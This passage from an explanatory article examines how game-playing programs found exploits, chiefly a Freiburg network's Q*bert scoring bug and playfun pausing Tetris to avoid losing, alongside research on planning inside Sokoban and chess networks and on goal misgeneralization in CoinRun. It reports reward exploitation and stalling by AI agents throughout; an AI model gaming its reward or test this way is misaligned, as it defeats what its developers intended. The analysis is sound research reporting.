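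- **Only the total score counted.** Many training methods give less credit for rewards that come later. Here, a player could waste time or lives early in the game at no cost if it made up the points afterwards. The researchers told The Register that the bug might appear only after such apparently poor play, in which case methods that learn from quick rewards would hardly ever find it.
- **Games could be long.** This probably mattered less. The bug earns about 40 points per decision, so it would overtake the middle run's 16,673 points after some 420 decisions. A far shorter limit would still have put the lucky variant in first place.

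Clipping the rewards might not have prevented this exploit either. Even if each reward counted as one point, an agent whose score kept rising for most of the game should earn more than one that played a few levels normally.

It's hard to say whether the simple method was better suited to finding the bug than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's method, all 798 variants contribute to the update according to rank, and the best contributes only about a quarter of one percent, so a single lucky game influences the direction of the search less. But the simple method found the bug in only one of three runs, compared with none of three for OpenAI's. The Freiburg group had also tried six different numbers of parents, from 10 to 400, before choosing 50 for the results it reported in detail. One run in three is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the simple method finds the bug.

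### From the emulator to a real console

At first, some players suspected that the fault was in the emulator. The user who described the three lost lives thought this more likely than an unknown bug in such an old game. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Atari emulator used in AI research does have such faults. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes one in Montezuma's Revenge that prevents a player on the last life from reaching the next level, a problem the original game doesn't have.

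Within weeks, at the end of March 2018, a player called gsampson35 reported in another AtariAge thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), that the bug had been found. A few days later, gsampson35 described a video of it on a real console. To trigger the bug, a player had to follow the network's pattern, pause for a split second when the level ended, and then move. At that point the player could reach only the bottom two rows.

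Repeating the network's exact moves on a real cartridge makes a red Coily appear, and the round then ends normally, according to the Atari Compendium, which credits Glen Sampson and Scott Stilphen alongside the Freiburg group. The player has to pause slightly before the first jump for the pyramid to stay and the score to keep rising. The site also explains how to score higher, by jumping when the cube underfoot is blue, and how to return to the normal game, by jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left. Kotaku Australia reported that players had also reproduced the bug in tool-assisted speedruns, using an emulator to prepare the button presses in advance.

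The bug was also less new than the paper suggests. In mckafka99's thread, a user called FujiSkunk recognised it from years of playing. It sometimes happened when FujiSkunk moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the board. FujiSkunk usually died soon afterwards and didn't notice the extra points. Another user remembered seeing the blinking pyramid once on a real console without knowing what had caused it. Both users posted these memories after seeing the news, so the details may not be exact. They suggest that people had run into the bug without working out how to use it. Training didn't need anyone to notice what had happened, because it had a score for every game.

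Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the video "certainly doesn't look right", but he doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. Davis had not written the code in question. According to Pixelated Arcade, Dave Hampton programmed the Atari 2600 version. It is therefore less surprising than Lehman and colleagues suggest that the original developers did not know about the bug.

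### What may go wrong in the cartridge

In July 2020, a user called ChildOfCv in the thread LS650 had started proposed an explanation based on how the game stores Coily's position.

The game keeps one byte for each row of the pyramid below the top, which stores the horizontal position of whatever is falling down that row. These bytes are next to each other in memory, and the next byte holds the countdown for the level bonus. When the countdown reaches zero, the level ends. If the game stored a position for a seventh row, which the pyramid doesn't have, it would overwrite the countdown.

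ChildOfCv thinks that Coily can end up in this seventh row because of another, known bug. A countdown controls Coily's movement. At 7 the game picks Coily's next cube, in the direction of Q*bert, and at 0 it puts Coily there. When a level ends, the game sets the countdown to 32, which holds Coily still. If the game has already picked a cube, the countdown passes 7 a second time, the game picks again, and Coily moves two rows instead of one. In the network's game, the level ended with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would take Coily past the bottom row and off the screen. The game would then keep overwriting the countdown with Coily's position, so the countdown would never reach 0.

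This would explain why the level doesn't end, why no enemy is visible and why Coily had to be on the board when FujiSkunk saw the bug. It explains less easily why a short pause makes the difference on a real console. ChildOfCv called it just a theory and had not yet checked it against the memory of a running game.

### Later agents

It isn't clear whether any later program has used the same bug. In their follow-up, Fuks and colleagues trained on nine Atari games, but not on Q*bert. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists one agent with 999,975 points in Q*bert, while others have about 28,000 or 157,000. A score this close to a million could come from the blinking pyramid or from very good ordinary play, since people have scored more than twice as much.

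The exact score may depend more on the scoring system than on the player. *First return, then explore* found that the score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over at a million and that the emulator counts this as a loss of a million points. If Q*bert has a similar limit, the best score a program can get is just below that limit, however it earns the points.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar bug in another old game, Montezuma's Revenge, that its researchers had not seen documented before. In a room with a rolling skull, the player jumps left from a rope and touches the platform where the skull moves. If the player is carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. Another key appears in the first room after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick, collecting points forever without leaving the level.

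## Did the Q*bert network look ahead while it played?

The Q*bert network probably did not look ahead, although nobody seems to have examined its inner workings closely enough to rule it out. It had no emulator in which to try out moves, and its design gave it little capacity to work out their consequences internally. But researchers who looked inside networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban found that some of them compute future moves without a separate search program.

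### From picture to joystick

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used almost the same network design as the deep Q-network, DeepMind's Atari player of 2015. For each decision, the program takes the current video frame and the frames four, eight and twelve earlier. Atari games flicker, so it merges each of these with the frame just before it, keeping the higher value for every pixel. It then turns the four merged images grey, shrinks them to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks them. Together they cover a little over a fifth of a second, enough to show which way something is moving.

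The images then pass through five layers. The first three are convolutional, meaning that each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. The fourth layer is dense, meaning that it calculates each of its 512 numbers from all the numbers in the third layer. The last layer produces one number for each joystick action.

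| Layer | Filter size | Numbers produced | Weights | Screen area behind each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 8 × 8 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,192 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Convolutional 2 | 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,768 | 20 × 20 pixels |
| Convolutional 3 | 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,864 | 36 × 36 pixels |
| Dense | none | 512 | 1,605,632 | whole screen |
| Output | none | one per action | 512 per action | whole screen |

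The player takes the action with the highest output and holds it for four frames. It then repeats the calculation on new images, without using any results from the previous one. Each decision takes about nine million multiplications, whether the position is easy or hard. By comparison, Murphy's playfun emulated about 680,000 frames of the game for each choice.

The network receives the score only as part of the screen image and has no separate input for reward. Nothing in the player compares the score before and after a move.

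### Why lookahead is unlikely but possible

Without save states, the player can't take back a hop that turns out badly. It also has no memory beyond its four images. The coloured cubes in them show where Q*bert has been, but nothing on the screen records the route the player was planning. If it somehow worked out a route of five hops, it would have to work out the rest again at the next decision.

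The network may still have looked ahead within a single decision. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a player as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. A fixed calculation could do all three. For example, some of the numbers in the network might represent the cube that Coily will reach next, and others the cube that Q*bert would reach with each joystick direction. The output layer could then give a low number to any direction in which the two would meet.

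That would be lookahead of one hop. But a simple rule, such as never hopping down and left when Coily is there, would produce the same actions without predicting anything. The difference matters only over several hops, and this network has few layers in which to compute them. Up to the third layer, each number depends on a patch less than half the screen's width. The dense layer is the first that can relate Q*bert to an enemy on the far side of the pyramid, and only the output layer comes after it. The network could still evaluate several short routes in parallel, but training would have had to produce a separate calculation for each.

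The scoring bug would be even harder to foresee. If ChildOfCv's theory is right, the bug depends on values in the console's memory that don't appear in the four images, so the network couldn't have worked out from the images alone that the level would fail to end. Training could have linked certain images to the hops that happened to trigger the bug, but the network would then be following a learned routine rather than looking ahead.

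### What the failed games show

The same network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in the number of idle moves at the start. One would expect such failures from a network following a routine. If it picks its hops from the pictures and the bug needs exact timing, a small shift at the start can put Coily in the wrong place at the end. A player that could foresee the bug would have adjusted its route.

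Idle moves don't disrupt every Q*bert network. Of the three networks trained for longer, the middle one scored almost the same in all 30 of its games. The trouble for the network that found the bug was therefore probably specific to the bug, which is also sensitive to timing on a real console, or to how that network reached it.

But a weak planner could fail in the same way if it saw only two hops ahead or didn't predict the timing. Even playfun, which had a perfect simulator, stacked its Tetris pieces so badly that it was about to lose when it paused the game. The failures therefore suggest that the Q*bert network didn't reliably foresee the bug, but they aren't evidence against short, inaccurate lookahead.

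Behaviour in other games is just as hard to interpret. In Alien, a network that the Freiburg group trained in the same way picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for eliminating them. This looks planned, although the player carried on after the invincibility had run out, as if it were following a fixed sequence. In Breakout, the best network made a hole in the wall of bricks and sent the ball through it, but it lost quickly from some other starting conditions. A learned routine would explain both the clever play and the failures, and so would a planner with a poor model of the game.

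### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban network

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the network. The most detailed work of this kind is on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues trained several types of network on the game for *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the networks had no simulator or built-in search procedure. One type did very well and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested it had learned to plan. But this evidence came only from behaviour, and complicated learned rules might have produced the same results.

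Bush and colleagues trained a network of this type and examined its internals. It has three layers, which run three times before every move, and it carries numbers over from one move to the next. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. After 250 million moves of training, the network solved 97.3 percent of levels it had not trained on.

The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers contained two facts about each square:

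- from which direction the player will next step onto it, if ever;
- in which direction the player will next push a box off it, if ever.

Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers recorded the network during 3,000 games and labelled every square with what happened later in the game. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that calculates a weighted total of one square's 32 numbers for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could hardly work out a route by itself. On 1,000 new games, these probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's numbers. Including the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future in the numbers for that square.

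The decoded answers, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network calculates. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. The plan changed after a few more rounds of calculation.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its next ten moves as an ordered list. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes given the board, so the network seems to store its plan more like a map than a list.

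### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the network used it, Bush and colleagues changed the network's numbers and watched what the player did. A probe recognises "never", for example, using a list of 32 weights. Adding this list to the network's numbers for a square makes them look more like "never".

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the player took the short route. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the player went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of about the same size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes:

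| Layer changed | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked surprisingly often, so the control was needed. But changes based on the probes' lists worked much better in every layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. This is good evidence that the player was following the plan.

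Extra time also improved the plan. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network ran 15 more rounds of calculation, and the decoded plan steadily came to match what the player later did more closely. The player also solved more of the difficult levels. The size of this gain depended on the network's design. A version with nine layers that ran once per move solved an extra 5.3 percent of medium-difficulty levels, while a version with one layer that ran nine times per move solved only an extra 0.8 percent. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as its plans became decodable.

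Networks of this type sometimes pause on their own. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which the player often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during the pause. Playfun gained in a similar way from pausing Bubble Bobble. The Q*bert network would gain nothing from waiting, because it has nowhere to store an unfinished calculation.

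### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of the mechanism. They found that they could read the plan without probes, directly from particular sets of numbers they call path channels. For instance, one channel might have high values on every square from which a box will move right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these 59 carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent.

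The network builds a route in roughly this way:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Filters extend these marks by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

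The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first. The filters in step 2 work as a partial model of the game because they encode where a box ends up after a push. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened these filters by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks they trained separately.

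They describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by running its own search. They also criticise the earlier probes for picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their interventions, changing the path channels for the player's movements redirected the player 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. So even an accurate probe may show only roughly which numbers matter.

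### Lookahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a lookahead search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network with the search switched off. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek summarise and extend that work in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

Jenner's group chose puzzles that were difficult for a weaker network and had one clearly best line of play. In one method, activation patching, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favored the correct move. Copying the values for the square where the player's piece would land two moves later, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Probes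 could also decode this later move. Cutting a single connection that carried information from its square to the first move's square often weakened the network's preference for the correct move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the same network looked further ahead. Probes could weakly decode information about the seventh move, counting both sides' moves. The results varied a lot between types of position. The network also seemed to consider alternatives, because disturbing the squares in one winning line often made it choose another.

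Sandmann and colleagues read out the move that the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared midway but was not the final answer. The usual signs of lookahead were present in these puzzles too, but the last layers shifted the choice toward safer moves. Weakening that shift recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead, and neither do the 22 low-scoring games of Q*bert.

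### How much of this applies to Q*bert

The networks with evidence of lookahead differ from the Q*bert network in several ways that probably matter:

| Network | Layers in sequence per decision | Memory between decisions | What training favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, repeating layers | 9 | Yes | High reward and accurate predictions of reward |
| Sokoban, without repetition | 24 blocks of two layers | No | The same |
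| Leela Chess Zero | 15 | No | Agreement with a lookahead search and with game results |
| Q*bert | 5 | No | A high total score |

The second Sokoban network is the most useful comparison because it shows planning may not need memory. Bush and colleagues found that the plan for the boxes kept getting clearer until about the tenth block, and the plan for the player until about the sixteenth. If the Q*bert network built routes this gradually, it would run out of layers almost at once.

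Training may matter just as much. Leela's network learned to reproduce the choices of a search, so it is less surprising that it contains something like a search. The Sokoban networks had a second output that learned to predict future reward. Evolution strategies did not train the Q*bert network to do either of these things.

Sokoban also requires more planning than Q*bert. The closest test so far to an arcade chase is Mini PacMan, a small maze game where ghosts chase the player. Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban-style network on it and found little sign of the plan they first looked for. They had more success decoding which squares the player would visit within the next 16 moves, but they called these results very preliminary and reported no interventions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the chess and Sokoban findings as specific to their tasks.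 Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Tests that could settle it

The Sokoban methods could be adapted to Q*bert, with some changes.

Researchers could record the 512 numbers of the dense layer and train probes on them to predict which cube Q*bert will stand on after one hop, two hops and so on. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for this kind of evidence, including predictions several steps ahead that clearly beat a suitable baseline. For Q*bert, the probes should beat probes trained only on the screen or on the numbers from an untrained network.

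A fixed network in a deterministic game can produce only about 30 different playthroughs, one for each number of idle moves. A probe covering 21 cubes would need more than 10,000 weights, so it could memorise those playthroughs. If the player always takes the same route, the probe could also infer its future position from its present one, whether or not the network calculates it. Researchers would need thousands of new positions, which they could create by loading save states and making random hops before the network takes over.

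**Changing the decoded positions.** If the probes worked, the next step would be to add the numbers for a different cube and see where the player goes. The dense layer feeds straight into the output, so almost any large change would alter the next hop. The result would be convincing if the player took a sensible route to the new cube over several hops much more often than it did after random changes of the same size. The researchers would have to repeat the change at every decision because the network has no memory.

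Researchers cannot give this network extra thinking time, because running it again on the same four images gives the same answer. They could instead train a new output layer on each of the earlier layers to see whether the choice of action develops in stages. They could also train deeper or repeating networks with the same evolution strategy and check whether more rounds of calculation improve play from unfamiliar positions.

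Even clear success would show only that the network looked ahead in ordinary play. To show that it foresaw the bug, researchers would have to find a sign of the coming points in the network before the level ended, and show that changing that sign made the player choose another route.

Nobody appears to have published such tests on the Q*bert network. Bush and colleagues outline a test for a Breakout player but did not run it. They would decode which bricks the player will remove over the next ten hits of the ball, then make it drill somewhere else. The code that liorfuks copied includes a script for replaying the network that finds the bug, so researchers would not have to repeat the training if the saved parameters still exist.

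## What happens to each exploit when the score, the game or the start is changed?

Playfun tests possible moves again every ten frames, so it should switch to other moves soon after an exploit stops working. The Q*bert network should make the same hops in response to the same pictures until someone retrains it. Nobody has tested the two systems on a matched set of changes, so only some of these outcomes are observations, and the rest are predictions based on how the programs work.

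| Change | Playfun | Q*bert network |
|---|---|---|
| A new objective | Predicted: acts on it at the next decision. Observed: Mario left a dead end after Murphy corrected the objective | Predicted: plays exactly as before until retrained |
| The flaw repaired | Predicted: takes the best remaining option | Predicted: makes the same preparations for a bug that no longer exists |
| A different start | Predicted: searches from the new position | Observed: triggers the bug in 8 of 30 games |
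| Random delays to the inputs | Predicted: can still pause, but loses exploits that need exact timing | Predicted: triggers the bug less often |

### A new objective

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, pausing beat playing on only because a timer counted as progress. If someone set the timer's weight to zero while Tetris was paused, playfun would press Start to resume and probably lose a few seconds later, because the change wouldn't make it any better at Tetris. Some effects of the old objective would last for a few more rounds, because the motif weights and the pool of futures reflect what scored well before.

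Murphy saw something similar in World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., which has a dead-end ledge with four coins. Before Murphy corrected the mistake in the program's weights, Mario would jump up for the coins and then keep jumping against the wall until time ran out. In one run of about a thousand processor-hours, Mario lost every life this way, started the game again and returned to the same ledge. After the correction, Mario took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level.

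This experiment didn't isolate the effect of the objective, because Murphy restarted the program instead of changing the weights mid-game, and learnfun may have picked different memory addresses the second time. But he had spent six weekends on that part of the level, mostly adjusting the search, and a better objective got Mario past it on the first try.

The Freiburg group's finished Q*bert network doesn't use a score to choose its moves, so counting completed levels instead of points would not change how it plays. Retraining it on completed levels would, because a variant that triggers the bug stays on the first level for the rest of the game. That variant would rank below any that reached the third level, and the updates would start to move away from the bug. Nobody has measured how many rounds this would take.

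### Taking away the Start button

Murphy called this "the start button problem". If the button is among the motifs, it often turns up during play in annoying ways, but he wrote that he didn't "feel good about simply blacklisting it". Banning it would also have gone against his aim of a method that isn't customised to any game, and many games can't begin without it.

Playfun might still press Start even if every motif containing it were deleted. When playfun makes an altered copy of its best future, it has a one in seven chance of swapping every button for its opposite: left for right, up for down, A for B and Select for Start. A future containing Select could therefore turn into one containing Start. A reliable ban would have to block Start in the emulator once the game had begun.

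With Start blocked, playfun would compare the remaining moves. Near the end of a lost game, it would probably favour moves without Down, since the slower fall delays the loss and lets more of the futures end before the loss occurs. It might still hold Down if the points for landing one more piece outweighed the delay. It would not need retraining to choose between these moves.

Murphy's alternative is to let playfun skip a turn, which would give it time to replace bad futures without adding frames to the movie. In a Tetris position with no escape, however, playfun might skip every turn from then on, so the movie would stop just before the loss. playfun would still be stalling, though without pressing Start.

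If someone repaired Q*bert so that the first level always ended normally, the network would still receive the same pictures and make the same hops until the end of that level. It would sacrifice three lives, as in the game on video, but it would gain nothing for them and would start the second level on its last life. It would then see ordinary pictures instead of blinking platforms, so its actions would change. How well it would play from there is unknown.

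The round also ended normally when people repeated the network's recorded moves on a real cartridge, but that doesn't show what the network would have done next.

### The coin that moved

The best evidence that trained players keep habits that no longer earn points comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used the platform game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained neural networks by trial and error on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

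The players still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a player keeps its skills in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same points, so the scores favoured neither goal.

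"Go right" describes the player's behaviour quite precisely. In another test, the researchers let the player pass through the wall at the end, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also produces a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, but the player ran straight past that spot. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to the estimates. The critic's estimates guide training but don't choose the moves during play, whereas playfun uses its estimates to choose every move.

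A player running right often hits the coin by accident, so counting coins alone would hide much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard player got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline player. Even this small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. *CoinRun* also describes a player that kept learning on the test levels without reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard player stayed stuck.

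More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting player could find coins anywhere. Players of a maze game needed more variety than this. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using that corner as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

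Every game in the Q*bert training runs contained the bug, so training provided no way to distinguish hops that would be useful without the bug from hops that were useful only because of it.

Langosco and colleagues point out that a player that exploits a badly chosen reward scores well on it, while a player with a misgeneralized goal, as in CoinRun, scores poorly. The Q*bert network was exploiting its reward. If the game were repaired and the network still played competently, it might turn out to have a misgeneralized goal instead.

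Playfun could also make the CoinRun mistake. If Murphy had recorded himself playing levels with the coin always at the right, learnfun would have found that the player's horizontal position rose steadily and given it a high weight. Playfun might then have run past a coin in the middle of a level, as the networks did. Something similar happened in The Karate Kid, where the main aim is to reduce an opponent's health, but learnfun can only find numbers that go up. Playfun's fighter used up his strongest kicks at once and threw punches when nobody was near. Playfun adapts quickly when its buttons have different effects, but learnfun fixes its measure of progress before play, much as training fixes a network's parameters.

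### A different starting position

Playfun can load any save state and search from there, but it might not find the same exploit. The Tetris pause should work from almost any losing position, because Start pauses the game whatever the board looks like. The lucky stomp in Super Mario Bros. needed two Goombas in the right places and a jump that peaked at the right moment. From another start, playfun would have to find a different trick, and it might not find one.

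The movie that playfun produces is far less flexible, because it would supply the same button presses from a different save state, whatever was on the screen.

The Q*bert network falls somewhere in between. It reacts to the screen, but its rules were fixed during training, and a few idle moves stopped most of its games from reaching the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that even the best networks in some games did not tolerate small changes in the game, although the training method might have been expected to help. They discuss earlier work suggesting that evolution strategies produce networks that tolerate small changes to their parameters, because these methods judge a network by how well slightly altered copies of it play.

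### When the console repeats the last input

Random starts are a weak test, since everything after the start is still deterministic. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger one in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a paper about the software that most researchers use to run Atari games. Their method, called sticky actions, sometimes repeats the previous input instead of carrying out the new one. If the player chooses action a, the game receives

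- a, with probability 1 − ς;
- the action it carried out on the previous frame, with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time and two frames late 5 percent of the time. If the player chooses an action every four frames, as the Q*bert network does, the old action lasts all four frames only once in 256 decisions. Most single delays are therefore trivial. But a trick that needs ten changes of input, each on exactly the right frame, would work only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), and one that needs twenty would work 0.3 percent of the time.

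Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute to show what determinism allows. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action only once from a given point to learn its result. It replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

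The researchers ran the Brute and DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) with and without sticky actions. These are average scores from the last 100 games of each run, after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
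| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 percent of its score in Asterix and 90 percent in Space Invaders, the two games in which it had beaten DQN. DQN never lost more than 11 percent. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes another research framework, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a more advanced method, but Rainbow stayed ahead. Sticky actions are the default in that framework, and Toromanoff and colleagues used them in all their experiments.

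These results don't show what would happen to the finished Q*bert network, because DQN trained with sticky actions throughout the sticky runs and could learn to cope with them. An earlier study by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues describe, is a closer comparison. It used HyperNEAT, another evolutionary method for producing game-playing networks, on 61 Atari games. Networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness, including repeated inputs. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but did better when conditions varied.

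The Q*bert network would probably do worse too, because its bug depends on timing and the only randomness in its training came from the idle moves at the start. To illustrate the weakness of random starts, Machado and colleagues cited Q*bert as a game whose bugs a player can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They wrote this before the Freiburg group published its result, and credited it to a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. They didn't say which bug Wang had in mind.

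For playfun, the effect would depend on where the randomness came from. If the emulator's save state included the numbers that determine which inputs are repeated, every rollout would repeat the same ones, with no uncertainty. If the randomness came from outside the save state, a rollout would show only one of several possible outcomes, so playfun could no longer reliably repeat a good future exactly. Its optimistic scoring would also become a weakness, because a future might score well through luck that won't happen again.

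Still, playfun would check the real position again every ten frames, while the Brute has nothing useful stored for a position it has never reached. The pause exploit should still work, since pressing Start a frame or two late still pauses the game, unless playfun tries it at the last possible moment. The Goomba stomp would often fail because it needs more exact timing, so the precision an exploit requires may matter as much here as how the player found it.

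### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

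Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left 10 percent. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, the two numbers change places. They also change places if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about either change will start going left.

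The test has to include that chance to learn, so the experimenter must make the change in a way the system could respond to, for example by keeping it in place over many trials. To check whether the mouse is adapting for the sake of the result or changing its behaviour for some other reason, the experimenter can also stop its choice from affecting where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect what the mouse chooses.

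If Start dropped the current Tetris piece to the bottom instead of pausing the game, pressing it would lose the game in playfun's next set of rollouts, and playfun would avoid it. If the buttons had no effect, every candidate would lead to the same result, and changing the objective would not change playfun's choice. Playfun therefore counts as an agent by this test, as long as the change also appears in its emulator. A change made only to the console on which someone later replays the movie would not affect its choices.

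If someone reversed the joystick so that pressing left moved the player right, the Q*bert network would still press the same direction when given the same picture, even if this took the player off the pyramid. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent. They treat a thermostat the same way, because an existing one would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room.

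The network together with its training process does pass the test. If the joystick were reversed, different variants would score well, so training would produce a different network. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

In practice the results would be less clear, because the proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents assumes that every agent always chooses the best available policy, and neither search does that. Only one of the three training runs found the big bug, and playfun's futures are partly random, so an experimenter would have to repeat each test many times to tell a real response from chance.

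The main objection is that the answer depends on how the experimenter describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model, and that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. Kenton's later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In *discovering agents*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that applying the test to a physical system, such as a spinal reflex, requires deciding what counts as its policy, and that this may have no objectively right answer.

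Whether playfun counts as an agent depends on what we call its policy. Its code is as fixed as the network's parameters. If the policy is the whole program, which takes in the game's state and a working emulator and returns ten frames of button presses, then the policy never changes and playfun isn't an agent. It counts as an agent only if the policy is what the program chooses after running its rollouts.

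The same thing can happen with a network. A CoinRun player trained with some randomly placed coins will go to a coin wherever it is. When the coin moves, the player's rule for turning pictures into button presses stays the same, but the direction it chooses changes to match.

One of the paper's researchers replied that repeated games offer a natural way to draw the line, since whatever stays the same within a game but can change between games belongs to the policy. The researcher also suggested a category of "proper agents", which would include humans but not spinal reflexes, for agents that can adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. Roman Leventov objected that people can change their whole approach in response to a single event, so a line between games may be in the wrong place for them.

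Playfun can more reasonably be called a proper agent than the Q*bert network can, because it can respond to new effects of its buttons without anyone retraining it. But it can respond only to changes that its emulator reproduces and that affect the bytes on its lists. The network's responses were fixed during training and depend only on its four pictures.

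## Which exploits does each kind of search reach?

Lookahead finds exploits that bring a benefit soon after the current position. Training can find exploits whose benefit comes much later in a game, but only if some variant happens to make the right moves and then scores better than the others. Some newer programs largely avoid this limitation by storing their progress in save states during a long search. Their developers then train a network on the best routes.

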